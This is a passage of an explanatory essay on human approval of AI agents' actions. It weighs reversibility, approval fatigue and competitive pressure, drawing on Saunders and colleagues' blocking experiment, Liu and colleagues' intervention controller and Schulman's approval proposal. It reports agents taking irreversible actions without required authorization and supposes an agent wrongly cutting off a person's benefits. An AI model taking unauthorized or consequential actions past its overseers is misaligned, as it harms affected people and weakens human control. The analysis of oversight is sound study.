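Precautions can be hard to reverse too. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's observation that a firm can't immediately get rid of its pollution-control equipment if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Similarly, a company that hires 50 people to approve an agent's actions can't easily go back to how it worked before if the agent turns out to be reliable.

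### Two experiments with intervention

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether a person could keep a learning program from making even one serious mistake. They used three Atari games and defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the game in slow motion and blocked every catastrophic move. A second program learned to imitate the person's decisions, then took over the blocking with the game at full speed.

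With oversight, there were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, compared with more than 10,000 in each game without it. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50. The blocking did not visibly harm learning. Programs that were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never stopped causing them.

The main cost was human time. Saunders and colleagues calculated it as

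time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

The safer a system becomes, the longer a person has to watch it to see a mistake. In Pong, the untrained program attempted catastrophic moves so often that a person could collect 120 examples in about four and a half hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt × 120 attempts). Once the program had learned to avoid these moves, it made about 100,000 observations for every attempt, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days.

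Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied how often a second program should overrule an AI agent in *Agents' Last Doubt*. They used simulated tasks in which the agent talks to a user and operates tools. At 1,036 decision points, they copied the simulated environment and tried each kind of action available: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. After each action, the agent finished the task alone. They used the 3,115 results to train a controller to choose the most promising kind of action.

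When the controller intervened at 93 percent of decision points, the average task score was 0.071 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when the agent was left alone. Liu and colleagues then made the controller hand back control after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row. With this change, it intervened at 23 percent of points, and the score rose by 0.034.

They varied this limit in a further test on unfamiliar tasks:

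| Share of decision points with an intervention | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 10% | +0.036 |
| 20% | +0.023 |
| 32% | +0.004 |
| 42% | −0.007 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero, but the trend is clear. This is partly because the controller learned from cases in which it intervened once and then left the agent alone, so constant intervention put it in situations it had not trained for. Liu and colleagues could not show that the controller did better than a fixed schedule of interventions at a similar rate, so the frequency of the interventions may have mattered more than their quality.

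Scores were higher, but the controller also increased the number of critical errors, in which the environment accepted an irreversible action without the required authorization. Starting with a reversible step offered little protection, as these errors occurred after 3.4 percent of reversible first steps and 3.7 percent of irreversible ones. After the first step, the agent worked alone and could still make an irreversible change.

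### Approval fatigue

People who approve an agent's requests rarely see a mistake, like someone watching a well-trained Pong player. Waghmare and Sufi's labels would have produced about 1.6 approval requests per ordinary run, so a company that ran its agent 100 times a day would receive about 160 requests a day. If one request in 500 is a mistake, the reviewer sees a mistake about every three days. Approving every request unread would be correct 99.8 percent of the time, and people who notice this may stop reading the requests, a problem called approval fatigue.

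Neither experiment measured how a person's attention changes over weeks of approving requests. Liu and colleagues used a program instead of a person. In Saunders's study, two of the researchers watched for a few hours, and even they made mistakes. When an early version of the Road Runner blocker failed, the team reviewed 20,000 frames of training data and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. After retraining, the death rate fell to a twentieth of its earlier level. Tiredness may not have caused the errors, but they show how much damage a few inattentive decisions can do when another system learns from them.

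The shop example gives a rough standard for how many bad prices a reviewer must catch to justify the delay. If the analyst catches a share q of bad prices and never rejects good ones, waiting is worth 3 + 5q. Acting at once is worth 5, so waiting is better only if the analyst catches more than 40 percent of bad prices. If the analyst approves everything, waiting is worth only 3, and the shop would do better without the review.

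A company can measure q by adding deliberately bad requests to the queue and counting how many the reviewer rejects, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. It would have to make sure that a test request had no effect if the reviewer approved it.

In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposes a more demanding kind of approval, in which an AI system would have to make sure a person understood the reasons for a consequential action and its benefits and drawbacks before taking it. The system might need to teach the person background and even give them a quiz. This would make careless approval much harder, but it is practical only for a few decisions. At ten minutes each, 160 requests a day would take almost 27 hours, while five would take 50 minutes.

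### Competitors who do not wait

Schulman expects a lot of pressure to drop such approvals, because AI-run companies could make decisions much faster than companies run by people, and a company that kept asking for approval would fall behind. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* similarly argues that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

Suppose a rival is likely to introduce similar prices while the shop waits, cutting the shop's gain in the good case from 20 to 12. Waiting is then worth 4, less than the 5 from acting at once. Acting at once with the option to undo the change is still worth 8, because the shop loses no time. Companies under competitive pressure may therefore keep backups and cancellation rights long after they have given up delays.

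Competition is more dangerous when other people bear some of the harm. If the shop bears only 2 of the 10 lost in the bad case, acting at once is worth 9 to the shop and waiting is worth 8. Acting at once is still worth only 5 to everyone combined. A legal requirement to wait could correct this incentive if it applied to every competitor and regulators could enforce it.

Schulman thinks the most serious flaw in his proposal is that regulators would be pressured to stop AI systems from doing things they should be able to do. His example is the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied to keep them. Similar lobbying could extend an approval rule meant for dangerous actions to harmless ones. A rule that covers only actions with serious and lasting effects on others would be easier to defend.

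### Delays that close options

Waiting can cause irreversible harm of its own. The OECD gives the example of climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait for better science. But greenhouse gases accumulate in the meantime, and some of the damage may be permanent. Both acting and waiting can have irreversible consequences, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine which is more cautious.

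Agents face urgent decisions too. If an agent finds a stolen password in use at two in the morning and nobody can approve a response until nine, the intruder has seven more hours to use the account. A better design would let the agent suspend the account at once, since a suspension is easy to reverse, and have a person decide in the morning whether to restore it.

### Serious harm that someone can reverse

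Suppose an agent wrongly stops a disabled person's benefit payments, and the agency restores them a month later with interest. The agency's records are then correct, but the person may have gone without medicine or been unable to pay the rent, so labeling the action reversible would give a false sense of safety.

The loss from undoing an action should include all the harm that occurs before the undo is complete. If including this harm raised the shop's loss in the bad case from 4 to 9, acting with an undo would be worth 5.5, compared with 8 for waiting.

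An approval rule based only on reversibility would miss actions that are reversible but consequential. Schulman's criterion is whether an action is consequential, and his examples are large transactions and decisions that significantly affect someone, such as firing them. An employer can rehire someone it fired by mistake, but the decision to fire them still deserves a careful check first.

### Combining the two measures

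Railway's rule combines speed and reversibility by making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast. Similarly, Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent act alone only when reversal is guaranteed and easy. Such rules are attractive mainly because they save human attention for the decisions that need it most. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends one minute reviewing each, the reviews take almost 17 hours. If only 20 of the actions are serious and hard to reverse, the person can spend five minutes on each of those and finish in an hour and 40 minutes.

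Liu and colleagues' controller makes a similar trade-off with a formula. It scores each kind of action as

value = chance of success − λ × interaction cost − η × chance of a critical error

where λ and η are weights that the designer chooses. This lets the controller avoid both needless questions and reckless changes. But in one of their main comparisons, Liu and colleagues set both weights to 1, which makes one critical error only as bad as one failed task. With that weight, a controller that raised the success rate by four percentage points and the critical error rate by three would count as an improvement. A company that worries about irreversible harm would need a much larger η, though the experiment doesn't show how well the controller would then perform.

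The trade-off also applies to decisions about the agent itself. A company may give an agent wider access, delete an old backup system or stop training staff to do the work by hand. These changes can look like routine improvements, but they make later mistakes harder to correct, so it makes sense to delay them and review them more carefully than the agent's daily work.

Using both measures on the same action is worthwhile mainly when neither is reliable. Suppose the shop's analyst catches 90 percent of bad prices. Suppose also that the shop can undo a bad price 80 percent of the time and otherwise takes the full loss of 10. Waiting alone is then worth 7.5, the undo alone is worth 7.4, and the two together are worth about 7.7. The second precaution adds little here because the stakes are low.

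Suppose that bad prices would cost the shop 1,000 instead of 10 whenever it failed to catch or undo them. The undo alone would be worth about −92, waiting alone about −42, and both together about −2. Using both is far better than using either alone, but the shop would do better still to reject the agent's proposal and keep its old prices.
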